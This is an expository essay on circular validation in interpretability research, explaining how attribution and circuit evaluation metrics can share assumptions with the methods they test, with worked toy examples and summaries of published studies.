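# Circular Validation of Interpretability Methods

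## Why explanations are hard to check, and what makes a check circular

Interpretability research tries to find out why AI models behave as they do. These models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that an automatic training process has set, so no programmer wrote down the reason for a particular output. Researchers therefore use explanation methods, which are procedures that take a model, and usually an input, and return an account of what drives the model's output. Somebody has to check that the account is true, because a doctor or a judge may act on it, and an AI developer may want to cite it in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Validation is circular when it relies on an assumption of the method being tested, so that the method can pass even if the assumption is false.

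A feature attribution is a common kind of explanation that scores each part of an input for its contribution to the output. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, use the example review "This movie is great. I love it.", which a model labels positive. To score the word "great", a researcher can mask it or replace it with "OK" and measure how far the model's confidence in "positive" falls.

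A circuit is an explanation of a model's internals that identifies a subset of components and connections which, according to the researcher, carries out a particular task. For example, if a text mentions Maria Lopez and "Maria" appears again later, a language model tends to predict "Lopez" next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the circuit behind this kind of repetition in a small two-layer model. One component copies information about each word to the next position, so the position of "Lopez" contains information about "Maria". A second component, the induction head, matches the new "Maria" to that information and so locates "Lopez".

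A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing an input. It rebuilds them as a sum of a few learned directions called latents. If one latent is active mainly on text about a certain breed of dog, someone may label it a "borzoi detector". Barez and colleagues give this label as an example of a human choice that may be subjective.

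### Faithfulness and plausibility

A person may find any of these accounts convincing even if it is wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for distinguishing faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. Lyu and colleagues describe two extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody, while a list of the words that readers themselves would have relied on would convince everybody, whatever the model had computed.

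Explanations are dangerous when they are highly plausible but have low faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not reflect the model's reasoning.

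Explanations are hard to check because, for most models, nobody knows the true reasons to compare them with. Human judges cannot supply those reasons. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. An answer key that people write in advance cannot supply them either, because it records how a person would solve the task. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model on multiple-choice reading comprehension, where it reached 65.7% accuracy, and then blanked out the questions. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. A faithful explanation of many of those answers would presumably give the question little weight, and would therefore be wrong according to a human answer key.

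Analyzing a network by hand also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A 2023 analysis proposed one algorithm, a 2024 analysis called that account incomplete and offered another, and a 2025 analysis found both incomplete.

So researchers fall back on proxies, measurable quantities that should come out well if the explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same reason for using them, and notes that different proxies rely on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Two popular proxies are comprehensiveness, which tests whether the output falls when researchers delete the top-ranked words, and sufficiency, which tests whether it stays up when they keep only those words. Jacovi and Goldberg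 trace both to the assumption that parts of an input contribute independently. That assumption is doubtful even for "not bad", where the effect of deleting "bad" depends on whether "not" is still there.

### Four forms of circular validation

A check is circular when the method being checked makes the same assumption as the proxy, and not merely because the proxy makes one. The two can come to share an assumption in four ways, which often overlap.

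A check is most plainly circular when its metric is the method's own objective. Ju and colleagues examine a metric that averages the drop in the model's predicted probability when the top-ranked words are modified. If the modification is limited to deleting one word, the metric becomes leave-one-out, a basic attribution method that scores each word by the drop its deletion causes. Grading leave-one-out with this one-word version compares the method with itself, and for any other method the grade measures resemblance to leave-one-out rather than faithfulness.

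A method and a metric may also compute different quantities but interfere with the model in the same way. To test a circuit, researchers usually replace the signals outside it with values from another prompt, averages or zeros, and check whether the model's output stays the same. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that scores from these tests guide both the search for circuits and their evaluation, and that the replacement changes the inputs to the circuit's own components. A circuit can then score well because it suits the replacement values. When they compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods, the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Their measure of how well circuits reproduce the answers also involves replacing signals, so it does not show how the undisturbed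 model works either.

A check can also be circular if its test data are generated from the method's own assumptions. Lyu and colleagues describe a test in which researchers shuffle the labels of a set of reviews, then change every article to "the" in reviews now labelled positive and to "a" in the rest. A model that beats chance on these data must be using the articles, so the right explanation is known. This is a fair test of whether a method can find one decisive kind of word. But words contribute separately in these data, so if a method assumes that they do, its success is little evidence about texts where words interact. Similarly, if an SAE does well on artificial activations made by adding up a few directions, this does not show that real activations have that structure. Lyu and colleagues therefore treat passing tests with known answers as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

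The remaining form uses the same data to find an explanation and to confirm it. Neuroscientists, who have studied this for longer, call it double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) took brain scans of people who were judging pictures of objects, in one task as animate or inanimate and in another as pleasant or unpleasant. They used all the scans to pick out the small volumes of brain tissue whose activity differed between conditions. They split the scans in two only after this selection, and used the patterns in one half to identify the conditions in the other. Accuracy was above 90% for both the task and the category of object. The same procedure gave equivalent results when applied to random numbers.

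When they made the selection without the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the task result also fell to chance, but the category result dropped to about 75% and remained significant, so the circular analysis had shown one real effect and one false one. They found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, though they did not think all 57 were wrong in their main claims. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, defines circularity more loosely, as presenting existing knowledge as new discovery, and estimates that it has affected more than three thousand studies in a decade.

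Circuit research is prone to double dipping, which means choosing an explanation and testing it on the same data. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that circuit methods often scan many candidates and refine hypotheses along the way, and that an estimate from a fixed sample can mislead in these cases. The well-understood remedy is to choose on one set of data and test on another. But fresh data don't help when a metric restates the method's objective, or when an intervention distorts the model in the same way on every prompt. Good statistical practice can therefore leave these problems unsolved, and perhaps hide them.

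Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten prominent interpretability papers and judged that eight wholly or partly used a validation score to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions this requires. They picked the papers by hand, and one person coded them. A larger audit of thirty papers used only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it cannot show what the full texts disclose. These results suggest a pattern, but they don't establish how common it is across the field.

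### How much a pass is worth

Some arithmetic shows what a shared assumption costs. The numbers are invented. Suppose that before any test an explanation has an even chance of being faithful, a prior of 0.5, and that a faithful explanation passes the test 95% of the time. What a pass is worth then depends on how often unfaithful explanations pass. If the test shares the method's assumption, most of them may get through, say 90%. By Bayes' rule, confidence after a pass is

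(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The test has changed confidence by about one percentage point. If only 20% of unfaithful explanations passed the test, the same calculation would give a confidence of about 0.83.

| Unfaithful explanations that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (shared assumption) | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 20% (more independent test) | 0.83 | 0.06 |

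When a check shares an assumption with the method it tests, a failure is more informative than a pass. With the shared assumption, 5% of faithful explanations fail and 10% of unfaithful ones do, so a failure still halves the odds that the explanation is faithful, while a pass raises them by only about 6%. Intuitively, a method that fails even when the check favors it has something wrong with it. This holds only as long as faithful explanations nearly always pass. If the shared assumption is false, a faithful explanation that does not depend on it may score badly, much as the better circuit scored below the worse one in Geng and colleagues' misranked pairs, and then a failure is weak evidence too.

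Running more tests of the same kind may not help. Suppose an explanation has passed the 20% test and confidence stands at 0.83. Passing a second test with the same pass rates and unrelated errors would raise confidence to about 0.96. But if unfaithful explanations passed the first test because of an assumption that the second test also makes, they might pass the second 95% of the time, as often as faithful ones do, and confidence would stay at 0.83. Geng and colleagues' work contains a realistic case. They compute three faithfulness scores from the same runs of the same altered network, each comparing the model's output with the circuit's by a different formula, and the wrong preference appears under all three. Three good scores from those runs are therefore much weaker evidence than good scores from three independent tests.

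### The case for sharing assumptions

Complaints about circularity can go too far. Kriegeskorte and colleagues themselves say that analysis is "always based on assumptions". Every measurement assumes something, so disqualifying tests for a shared assumption alone would rule out all of them.

A better defence is that a metric may simply define what importance means. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that asking for a faithful explanation is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation is meant to claim. Picking out "great" in the movie review could mean that the verdict depends on the word, or that the word is enough to produce the verdict. Suppose "great" and "love" would each be enough alone. Then "great" scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness, because deleting it leaves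 "love", which still produces the verdict. Neither score is a measurement error, since the two metrics measure different things. On this view, a method and a metric that address the same question share a definition of importance, and that is no reason for suspicion.

Shanklin and colleagues' own example is the notice in which a US lender must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that divides the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among factors such as credit history, and reports the factors with the largest shares. The law does not define a principal reason as a large share of that gap. If it did, computing the shares again would be a proper way to check the notice. The official interpretation requires no single method, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the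 setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open.

An explanation can still be good if it was produced by optimising the metric used to judge it. Lyu and colleagues note that a search that directly optimises sufficiency and comprehensiveness also does decently on several other metrics, and they suggest using it as a strong baseline.

The defence seems right, but it covers only claims that stay within the definition. The claim that deleting "great" lowers the model's confidence is safe, because it states only what was measured. The claim that the model called the review positive because of "great" goes further. The deletion leaves "This movie is.", a sentence unlike most of what the model saw in training, and its confidence may have fallen for that reason. Claims about circuits and latents nearly always go further too, and Shanklin and colleagues limit their argument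 to attributions and selected sets of input features. Even for these, they don't settle whether the choice of what replaces a removed feature is part of the definition or part of the measuring procedure. If it is part of the definition, whoever chooses a blank over a substitute word is deciding what "important" means and should give a reason. If it is part of the procedure, a bad choice is an error, and a method that makes the same choice will have the same error.

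## When the metric already defines the best explanation

A faithfulness metric scores every possible explanation of an output, so some explanation must have the best score. A method built to find that explanation will get the best score on every input, which is the simplest form of circular validation. Feature attributions are a clear example because the methods and metrics are simple enough to work out by hand.

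### Four attribution methods

A hypothetical model reads texts made of three words, A, B and C. It outputs 0.1, plus 0.8 if A or B (or both) is present, plus 0.05 if C is present, so the full text gets 0.95. A and B could be "great" and "love" in the earlier film review, if either word is enough for a positive verdict.

Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, deletes one word at a time and records how far the output falls. Deleting A or B alone doesn't change the output, because the other word is still there. Occlusion therefore scores A, B and C as 0, 0 and 0.05.

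SHAP estimates Shapley values, an idea from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the change it makes when it is added to the text, averaged over every order in which the words could be added. A contributes 0.8 if it is added before B and nothing if it is added after, so its value is 0.4. B's value is also 0.4, and C's is 0.05.

LIME deletes many random sets of words, fits a linear regression to the model's outputs, and uses the coefficients as scores. It gives more weight to texts that are close to the original.

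Integrated gradients moves the numbers that represent an input from a baseline, such as all zeros, to their real values in small steps, and adds up how sensitive the output is at each step. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. A method that used only that slope would give the feature little importance, while integrated gradients gives it 0.993, the full rise in output.

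### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two curves

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined the two most popular metrics. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full text, and let r be the words that the explanation ranks highest. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

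High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. Both depend on how many words r contains, so DeYoung and colleagues also averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They called the metrics simple and described the best way to measure faithfulness as "an open question".

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, average over every possible cut instead, from no words to all L of them:

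comprehensiveness = 1/(L+1) × the sum, for k = 0 to L, of [f(x) − f(x without the top k words)]

sufficiency = 1/(L+1) × the sum, for k = 0 to L, of [f(x) − f(the top k words alone)]

These averages correspond to two curves. The deletion curve plots the model's output as words are removed, most important first. The insertion curve plots it as words are added to an empty text in the same order. Comprehensiveness is f(x) minus the average height of the deletion curve, and sufficiency is f(x) minus the average height of the insertion curve. For a given text and replacement rule for deleted words, each average therefore ranks explanations the same way as its curve.

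In the three-word model, the Shapley values rank A and B above C. The deletion curve is 0.95, 0.95, 0.15, 0.10, which averages 0.5375, so comprehensiveness is 0.4125. Occlusion ranks C first, which gives a curve of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 and a comprehensiveness of only 0.2375. For sufficiency, where lower is better, the scores swap, and Shapley gets 0.2375 while occlusion gets 0.4125. This happens because one order is the reverse of the other, so keeping the top words of one means deleting the top words of the other.

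### Solving a metric

Zhou and Shah say that an explanation e* solves a metric m on an input x if m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every explanation e, where an explanation is any list of one score per word. (They first flip the sign of any metric where lower is better.)

For a two-class model, occlusion gets the best possible score on two published metrics. One checks whether deleting the top-ranked word flips the model's decision. The other, deletion rank correlation, deletes each word separately and compares the ranking of the resulting falls in output with the ranking of the scores. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions. Occlusion's scores are these falls in output, so its correlation is 1. Its top-ranked word is the one that causes the largest fall, so if any single deletion can flip the decision, deleting that word will. With more than two classes, this second result can fail,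 because a smaller fall may flip the decision if it all goes to one rival class. In the three-word model, occlusion gets a correlation of 1 and Shapley gets −1, the worst possible.

One could object that these two metrics are poor. Zhou and Shah concede that checking one deletion is too strict for a sentence like "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." So they turned to two other metrics and looked for the explanation that maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

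Only the order of the words matters to this difference, but trying every order is hopeless. Their average sentence has 19 words, which can be ordered in more than 10^17 ways. Fortunately the difference is a sum with one term for each cut, and each term depends only on which words rank above the cut. That makes it possible to build the ranking from the top down with a beam search:

1. Try each word in first place, and compute the term for a cut after one word.
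2. Keep the best few partial rankings. The number kept is the beam size.
3. Extend each of these with every word it does not yet contain, add the next term, and again keep the best few.
4. Once every word has a place, choose the ranking with the best total.
5. Turn the ranks into scores, and shift them all by one constant so that as many as possible have the right sign. A word whose deletion raises the output should score below zero.

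On the three-word model, a search with a beam size of one starts by scoring each word in first place. A scores 0 for comprehensiveness minus 0.05 for sufficiency, a total of −0.05, and B scores the same. C scores 0.05 minus 0.80, a total of −0.75. The search keeps A, then puts B second because B scores 0.75 there and C scores 0.05, which gives the Shapley order. If the search had used comprehensiveness alone, it would have put C first, because deleting A alone scores 0, and could then have done no better than 0.2375. A beam size of two avoids this by keeping A as a candidate for another round.

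Zhou and Shah tested the search, with a beam size of 100, on a sentiment classifier and sentences from film reviews.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
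| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search was also slightly faster than LIME, taking 4.37 seconds compared with 4.75. With a beam size of one, it took 0.38 seconds and still reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717. Anyone who thinks these two metrics measure the quality of an explanation has little reason to use LIME or SHAP.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proposed an earlier metric, infidelity, which measures how well the scores predict the effect of deleting words. If several words are deleted, their scores should add up to the fall in output. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions over a chosen distribution of deletions. The scores with the lowest error follow from a formula, much like the coefficients of a least-squares regression.

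Those scores depend on which deletions the metric uses. If it removes one word at a time, the solution is occlusion. If every combination of words is equally likely to be deleted, the solution for the three-word model is 0.3, 0.3 and −0.05. The negative score implies that C lowers the output, although adding C always raises it by 0.05. The regression lowers C's score to offset unavoidable errors on A and B. An explanation can therefore be the best possible under a reasonable-looking metric and still get the direction of an effect wrong.

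### The duality of definitions and metrics

Zhou and Shah call the general point a definition-evaluation duality. Any metric defines a method, namely the one that returns whatever solves the metric. Conversely, any method can be given a metric that ranks it first. If d(x) is the method's own explanation of x, the metric

m(x, e) = −‖e − d(x)‖

measures how far another explanation e is from it. The method scores 0 and every different explanation scores less. They acknowledge that using such a metric looks like "circular logic", and nobody would publish it as evidence. But deletion rank correlation comes close to being this metric for occlusion, and its name does not give that away.

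The three-word model shows how far the choice of metric can decide the result:

| Metric | Occlusion (0, 0, 0.05) | Shapley (0.4, 0.4, 0.05) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion rank correlation | 1 | −1 | Occlusion |
| Infidelity, one word deleted at a time | 0 | 0.107 | Occlusion |
| Infidelity, all combinations equally likely | 0.16 | 0.08 | Shapley |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.2375 | 0.4125 | Shapley |
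| Sufficiency | 0.4125 | 0.2375 | Shapley |

Both explanations are correct. C is the only word whose deletion alone changes the output, and A and B are together responsible for most of the output. Each metric gives a higher score to the explanation that fits its own definition of importance.

The choice between these ideas can matter a lot in practice. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a rejected loan applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give each of the two combined factors 2 points, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either one of the combined factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. Here changing one factor at a time gives the applicant better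 advice. If either factor alone were enough to trigger the penalty, changing one at a time would miss both, just as occlusion misses A and B.

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) rewrites ten faithfulness metrics in a common notation and proves that a single explanation would be optimal on all ten, a result it describes as providing a ground truth. But the theorem assumes there is an explanation whose scores track the effects of every possible set of deletions as well as any scores could. For the three-word model, the proof would require scores that put all sets of words in the right order, which is impossible. Deleting C has a larger effect than deleting B, so C would need the higher score, but deleting A and B has a larger effect than deleting A and C, so B would need the higher score.

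Shanklin and colleagues prove that the conflict can be three-way. They construct a model with four features and three explanations of the same output, and a different explanation scores best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model is well behaved in that adding a feature never lowers its output.

Guo and colleagues then trained a network to produce explanations that score well on the ten metrics. They collected explanations from existing methods, used the metrics to filter out the weaker ones, and trained on the rest, with a second objective that rewards the correlation in their theorem. Across 12 tasks, the network had the best overall faithfulness on the same metrics. This is good evidence that the training worked, but much weaker evidence that the explanations are truer to the models, since the network was trained to do well on those metrics.

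### The Goodhart worry

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The beam search might get its high scores by exploiting quirks in two formulas. To check for this, Zhou and Shah tried the search on several tests that it had not optimised for.

The search did well on most of the tests. It flipped the model's decision after deleting 25.2% of the words on average, the lowest figure for any method; the figure for LIME was 28.1%. Deleting its top-ranked word flipped 25.0% of decisions, against 26.4% for occlusion, which is optimal on that test. Its deletion rank correlation was 0.438, behind LIME at 0.527 and occlusion at 1. When random noise was added to its rankings, its scores fell only a little faster than those of other methods. They should have collapsed if the search had relied on words that matter only in one odd fragment of a sentence.

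This reply rules out the crudest form of gaming, but most of the tests are very similar to the target metric. The share of words needed to flip a decision is the point where the deletion curve crosses the decision threshold, and the search had been pushing that curve down. All these tests delete words from the input to the same classifier, so none of them would reveal a fault they share with comprehensiveness.

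More independent evidence comes from models retrained on reviews altered so that planted words determine the label. When the clue was one inserted word, the search, LIME and occlusion all found it every time. When the clue was a whole sentence inserted only in positive reviews, the search placed 92% of the planted words at the top of its ranking and LIME placed 84%. When both classes contained such a sentence, the search placed 67% there, and LIME and occlusion each placed 72%. The search beat LIME only when the sentence was limited to positive reviews, and Zhou and Shah attribute that result to a match between that set-up and how comprehensiveness and sufficiency are computed. The search looks roughly as good as LIME, and its large lead on comprehensiveness overstates its advantage.

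Changing the model can also raise the scores, even if the explanations stay the same. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, wrapped a classifier in a detector that recognises whether words have been removed from a text. Whole texts go to the original classifier, so its predictions on them don't change. If the input contains only the top-ranked words, the wrapper gives the predicted label full confidence, and if those words have been removed, it gives that label zero confidence.

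On movie reviews, the comprehensiveness of one method's explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above LIME's 0.38 on the original classifier. The explanations of whole reviews stayed essentially the same. Zhou and Shah kept the model fixed, so their results remain valid. But a comprehensiveness score evidently depends on how a model treats fragments, which can differ from how it treats the texts that people want explained. The problem is more serious if whoever reports the score also trained the model.

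### Who grades the metrics?

Since metrics can be solved, gamed and set against each other, it would help to know which to trust. Ju and colleagues listed "logic traps", evaluations that seem sound but don't support their conclusions. The first two, already discussed, are using human reasoning as ground truth and using one attribution method as ground truth for another.

Their experiment on the second trap compared three methods on a sentiment classifier. Occlusion scored highest when the metric deleted words, with 0.541 against 0.477 and 0.466. A method that replaces words with likely substitutes scored highest when the metric did the same, with 0.391 against 0.378 and 0.324. The third method, which blanks out the rest of the sentence, scored lowest both times. So they built a metric that blanks out unimportant words, and that method scored highest on it, with 0.978.

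The third trap, in stability tests, is to assume that a model that gives the same answer has reasoned the same way. Researchers sometimes reword a sentence slightly, find that the attribution changes but the prediction doesn't, and conclude that the attribution method is unreliable. But the model may have reached the same answer in a different way. With two possible answers, even a model that chose at random would repeat its answer half the time. If the reasoning has changed, a faithful method should give a different explanation, which would lower its score on this test.

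Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed measuring the quality of a metric by its diagnosticity, the probability that it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. To estimate this, they needed pairs in which the more faithful explanation was known. They made 8,000 pairs for each dataset and model by matching an explanation from an existing method, such as LIME, occlusion or integrated gradients, with one made of random scores. They assumed that the first was very likely to be more faithful.

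Averaged over three datasets, comprehensiveness scored the supposedly better explanation higher 76.7% of the time on one type of model and 75.5% on another. For sufficiency, the figures were 73.6% and 75.1%. Checking whether the top word flips the decision succeeded only 8.1% and 10.5% of the time, mainly because it usually gives both explanations the same score, which counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are also among the quickest to compute.

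The recommendation assumes that few of the pairs are the wrong way round. The paper proves that its estimate is close to the true diagnosticity under this condition, but it argues for the condition without measuring it. If a fifth of the pairs were the wrong way round, a perfect metric would score 80%. A score of 77% could therefore come from a mediocre metric tested on mostly correct pairs, or from a very good metric tested on pairs that are often reversed. Some of the methods that supply the "faithful" explanations also delete words, which could help metrics that do the same. And if researchers pick a metric because it ranks existing methods above random scores, they can't then cite that ranking as evidence that those methods are faithful. Ranking methods above random scores is also easier than the metrics' usual task, which is to choose between methods that are all better than random.

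The results of this kind of test are also fragile. On film-review sentences, Chan and colleagues found the highest diagnosticity for a metric that adds words from least to most important and checks whether the output climbs steadily. Zhou and Shah used a close variant on sentences from the same dataset, and random scores got 0.599, while the best real method got 0.521. They traced the problem to words that count against the prediction. A correct explanation ranks these words lowest, so they are added first and the output dips before it climbs, whereas random orders produce a steadier rise. This variant therefore penalises explanations that correctly identify the opposing words. One version correlates the output with the importance scores and the other only with their order, and this difference may be enough to make a leading metric rank random scores above real explanations.

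In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, two metrics disagree about which of four explanations of the same prediction is best. LIME ranks last on sufficiency but first on the fraction of words needed to flip the decision, while occlusion ranks first on sufficiency and last on the other metric. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that metrics also disagree on tabular data, which leaves users unsure which explanation to choose. Sarpong and Commey recommend evaluating a method on several diverse metrics and reporting where they disagree, which is sensible as long as the metrics don't all work by deleting words.

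Their survey also identifies a check that some methods can't fail. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline. Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy this by construction, so, as Sarpong and Commey point out, they pass trivially, while methods that were never meant to satisfy it are penalized. In the three-word model, the scores should add up to 0.85. The Shapley values do, but occlusion's scores add up to 0.05. An absurd explanation that gave A and B nothing and C the whole 0.85 would also pass. Checking completeness is still useful for integrated gradients, because scores that don't add up are a sign that the calculation used too few steps.

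## When method and metric remove features in the same way

Most of the metrics in the previous section remove words from a text, as do occlusion, SHAP and LIME. But most models can't process an input with a part missing. An image classifier needs a number for every pixel, so removing a pixel means giving it another value, such as black, the image's average colour or a blur of its surroundings. The rule for choosing this value is the removal operator. A few kinds of model can leave features out directly, including transformers and models built from decision trees (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024, *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*).

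If a method and a metric remove features with the same operator, and that operator simulates absence poorly, both will assign the wrong importance to the same features. The metric will then seem to confirm the method's mistake.

### A two-feature example

If a model's output is f = (1 − x1) + 0.2 × x2, the input x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 gives an output of 1.2, mostly because x1 is low. If occlusion removes features by setting them to zero, removing x1 changes nothing, because x1 is already zero. Occlusion therefore assigns 0 to x1 and 0.2 to x2. A deletion metric that also sets features to zero gives this attribution a good score, because it measures the same changes in output.

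If the replacement value is 0.5, removing x1 lowers the output by 0.5 and removing x2 lowers it by 0.1, so the ranking reverses. The table gives the average height of the deletion curve for each ranking, where lower is better.

| Order of removal | Metric uses 0 | Metric uses 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x2 first (from occlusion with 0) | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| x1 first (from occlusion with 0.5) | 1.13 | 0.83 |

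The ranking that scores best is the one whose method uses the same replacement value as the metric. If x1 is usually around 0.5 in the data, 0.5 is a reasonable neutral value and zero is an extreme one, but agreement between a method and a metric that both use zero does not reveal this.

Something similar can happen with real images. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) warns that replacing pixels with zero may not change the output if the background is black. In white handwriting on a black background, a classifier may depend on the black gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8, but replacing those pixels with zero leaves the image unchanged.

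To see how much a shared operator helps, Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values for an image classifier with four operators: the average colour, patches from random training images, colours sampled from the image itself, and inpainting, which fills a hole from the surrounding pixels. They then graded each set of values with all four. The matching set scored best in three cases and came within 0.0015 of the best in the fourth. When the metric used inpainting, the matching set scored 0.47 and the worst mismatched set scored 0.40, on a scale where random explanations get zero.

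However, even that mismatched set beat every other kind of method in the comparison. The closest, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, scored 0.35. The shared operator raised the score here, but it did not determine which kind of method ranked first.

A result is harder to interpret when the same people modify both the method and the metric. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) introduced modified versions of both occlusion and the deletion metric. The modified occlusion outperformed the original mainly under the modified metric. Removing features in the same way in both would produce this pattern, but so would a better method combined with a more sensitive metric.

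### Rankings that change with the operator

For images, researchers usually call the deletion test pixel flipping. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes replacing the "flipped" pixels with a placeholder value.

Blücher and colleagues ran 40 versions of this test on 100 photographs, varying the operator, the size of the patches and the classifier. The versions produced 17 different rankings of the same attribution methods. When the researchers removed the least important patches first, where a slow fall is better, they got 23 different rankings. In one comparison of three methods, integrated gradients ranked first when patches from other training images replaced the removed ones, and last when a diffusion model (a type of image generator) filled them in. Anyone who wanted a particular method to win could look for a version that favoured it.

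Wickstrøm and colleagues searched 18 combinations of common settings: three sizes of removal step, three replacements (two kinds of random noise and a blur), and whether to rescale the attribution scores. On handwritten digits, changing only the replacement changed which method scored best. With uniform noise, the plain gradient scored best at 20.23 and LRP scored worst at 25.19, where lower is better. With blur, LRP scored best at 19.31 and the plain gradient scored 22.96.

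On a set of chest X-rays, the search could make any of the three tested methods come first, though two of the wins were by 0.4 or less. On ordinary photographs, the plain gradient stayed first throughout the search. Manipulation therefore has limits, but readers who see only one set of results cannot tell whether someone searched for it.

The size of the removed region also affects how much the choice of replacement changes a metric's results. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues) compared black, white and two kinds of random replacement. The rank correlation between results with different replacements was sometimes below 0.2 for pixel flipping, but always above 0.85 for a similar metric that replaces square patches.

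Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every plausible setting and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a convenient setting, but somebody still has to decide which settings are plausible. Averaging also can't correct a fault that all the settings share, such as producing images unlike any in the training data.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A model's output may be erratic on an out-of-distribution input, which is one unlike those the model was trained on. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, tested how badly this affects pixel flipping by including an explanation made of random scores. At first, removing random pixels lowered the classifier's score faster than removing the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method. Pixel flipping treats a faster drop as the sign of a better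 explanation, so at this stage the random explanation rated better than Grad-CAM's.

Wang and Wang suspected that the arrangement of the pixels was responsible. Grad-CAM highlights connected regions, while random removal scatters isolated dots across the image, and the three real methods that also produced scattered pixels always beat the three that didn't. To separate the two effects, they used Grad-CAM to select a region and then removed random pixels within it. This lowered the score faster than either Grad-CAM or random removal alone. Both the loss of information in the pixels and the strange speckled pattern seem to lower the score, so a rapid drop doesn't show that an explanation found the important pixels.

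Better filling may not fully solve this. In a pixel-flipping test with inpainting, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found that the curve for integrated gradients fell fastest at first and then stalled. The review connects this with adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that mislead a model.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. When removing features makes an input unlike the training data, the output may instead depend heavily on the random numbers the network started with. The usual complaint about such inputs is that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal think this argument is too weak,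 because for one fixed model, replacing the features clearly caused the change in output.

Their example is a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a label, a researcher replaces the word with a mask symbol and measures how much the model's output changes. The model always gives the same output for the mask, but that output is arbitrary because the mask never appeared in the training data. Every explanation subtracts this arbitrary number. A metric that uses the same mask subtracts it too, so it cannot expose the problem.

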